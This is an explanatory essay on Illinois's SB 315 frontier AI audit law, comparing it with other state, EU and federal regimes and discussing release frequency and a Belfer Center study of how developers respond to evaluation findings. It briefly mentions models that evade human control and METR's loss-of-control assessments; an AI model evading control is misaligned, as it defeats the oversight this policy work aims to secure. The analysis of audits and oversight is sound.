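Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Developers can't easily leave the law's scope by describing their revenue differently, whereas employers in New York can leave the scope of the law there by describing their hiring process differently. From 2027 large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have.

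From January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, and handles risks from its internal use of the models.

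The developer must then hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor's main job is to compare what the developer did with what it promised. Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to holding back any model that scores above 30%. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test, what the score was, and who approved the release, but need not judge whether 30% was a sensible limit. Vague promises are easier to keep, so the audit may encourage vaguer frameworks.

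Even so, a compliance audit could find important faults. If Anthropic had promised in such a framework to run its biological-weapons filters on all conversations, an auditor who checked the contractors' conversations would have found that the filters were off. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor therefore has reason to compare a developer's public claims with its internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

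The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether the materials include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run new tests may have to argue for access to the model.

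Illinois defines independence more loosely than New York in some ways and more strictly in others. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand frontier model safety, which New York does not require. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money from a developer's products could audit that developer.

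The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- the methods and information that the auditor used
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it normally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials also get a redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, though the Act allows redactions there too.

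Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company can be penalized for skipping the audit as well as for breaking its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Attorney General could use an auditor's published finding as evidence, so an unfavorable audit has more legal weight in Illinois than in New York, where the hiring law allows an employer to publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool.

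A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It need not wait for an auditor, so the yearly audit is not validation before first use. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the first reports could appear late in 2028 or afterwards.

### Laws that require disclosure only

Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this kind, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report incidents, but neither requires a comparable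 audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes this as the difference between documents that developers write about themselves and independent verification.

In Europe, developers who sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test the most capable models. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. These evaluators test the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor might complete an audit without running the model.

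A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This comes closest to a check before first use, though by the government rather than a hired auditor. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the arrangement had become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what happens when a model does badly.

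More rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists proposals for a single testing body, government approval before release, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and private organisations that would certify models. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

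### Five releases between two audits

OpenAI released at least five numbered versions of its main model between early December 2025 and early December 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This count leaves out specialised and smaller models, as well as changes to instructions and software, which can also cause faults. An auditor who tested the newest model every 5 December would have tested only one of these five, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 2026. The other four would have been released and replaced between audits.

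At that pace a new version appears about every ten weeks, so even an audit every three months would sometimes miss one. To test each version before release, evaluators would have to work on the developer's schedule. They try to do this in the voluntary tests, but those have gaps too. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with no OpenAI model between them. Other evaluators may have tested the versions missing from this list.

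The Illinois audit has less of this problem because it covers the company's conduct over the year. An auditor can check the records of all five releases to see whether staff followed the framework each time. One skipped test would suggest that the procedure is weak, and the developer could correct that before the next release. The audit does nothing for people the earlier model has already harmed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That is more often than the audit, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

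Pooling a year of data can hide a recent change in hiring software. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants throughout the year. It selects 45% of Black applicants for the first nine months, then 35% for the last three, after the vendor updates it. The impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If applications arrive evenly, an auditor who pools the whole year gets a selection rate of 42.5% for Black applicants and a ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable. The rules allow auditors to calculate the ratio separately for each version, which would expose the change, but don't require it. Local Law 144 doesn't require a new audit after an update either, so an employer could use the changed tool for almost another year before the next audit was due.

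### What companies do with the findings

How often developers act on what outsiders find is the subject of the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which a team led by Stephen Casper published in November 2026. The team collected evaluations of leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and sorted the findings in steps:

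| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a safety hazard by developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 |

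So 86% of the significant findings had no such response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count.

This is a strict test, and a company can fail it even after fixing the problem. Developers have good reason not to announce how they closed a security hole, since the details might help the next attacker. They may train the fault out of the next model along with many others and never mention it. They may also have already known about it, and so see no reason to credit the evaluator. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of significant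 findings rather than 14%. We can't tell from the public record which figure is closer.

Some responses that do count may not have worked, because a company can add a safeguard, announce it and credit the evaluator without anyone testing whether the safeguard stops the behaviour. Other researchers might also judge differently which risks are significant and which responses are proportionate. The 86% is therefore best read as a measure of how little the public can confirm. That is still a serious weakness, because a customer who learns of a dangerous fault usually cannot find out whether it is still there.

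Governments' responses were only slightly more visible. The Belfer Center found documentation that 40 of the 211 adverse findings were used in policy, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

The energy company had such a procedure for its 900 most critical spreadsheets. Lemon and Ferguson give no error counts to compare with the Belfer Center's figure, but every file in the project had someone assigned to repair it and someone independent to check the result. In New York, by contrast, the Comptroller found that the department had not followed up on its few enforcement actions to make sure that employers fixed the problems. In Illinois, an auditor must recommend improvements where appropriate, and it will be up to the next year's auditor to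 notice if the developer ignored them.

A state could add the missing steps by requiring the developer to say publicly, within a fixed time, whether it accepts each finding, what it has changed, and who retested the model. Sensitive details could go to the regulator alone. Retesting a model would take far more work than retesting a spreadsheet, where a second person can read the corrected formula. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of questions, an evaluator who asks 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If the developer then reports that it has halved the rate, the evaluator needs to ask each version about 4,700 questions to have a good chance of confirming the drop.
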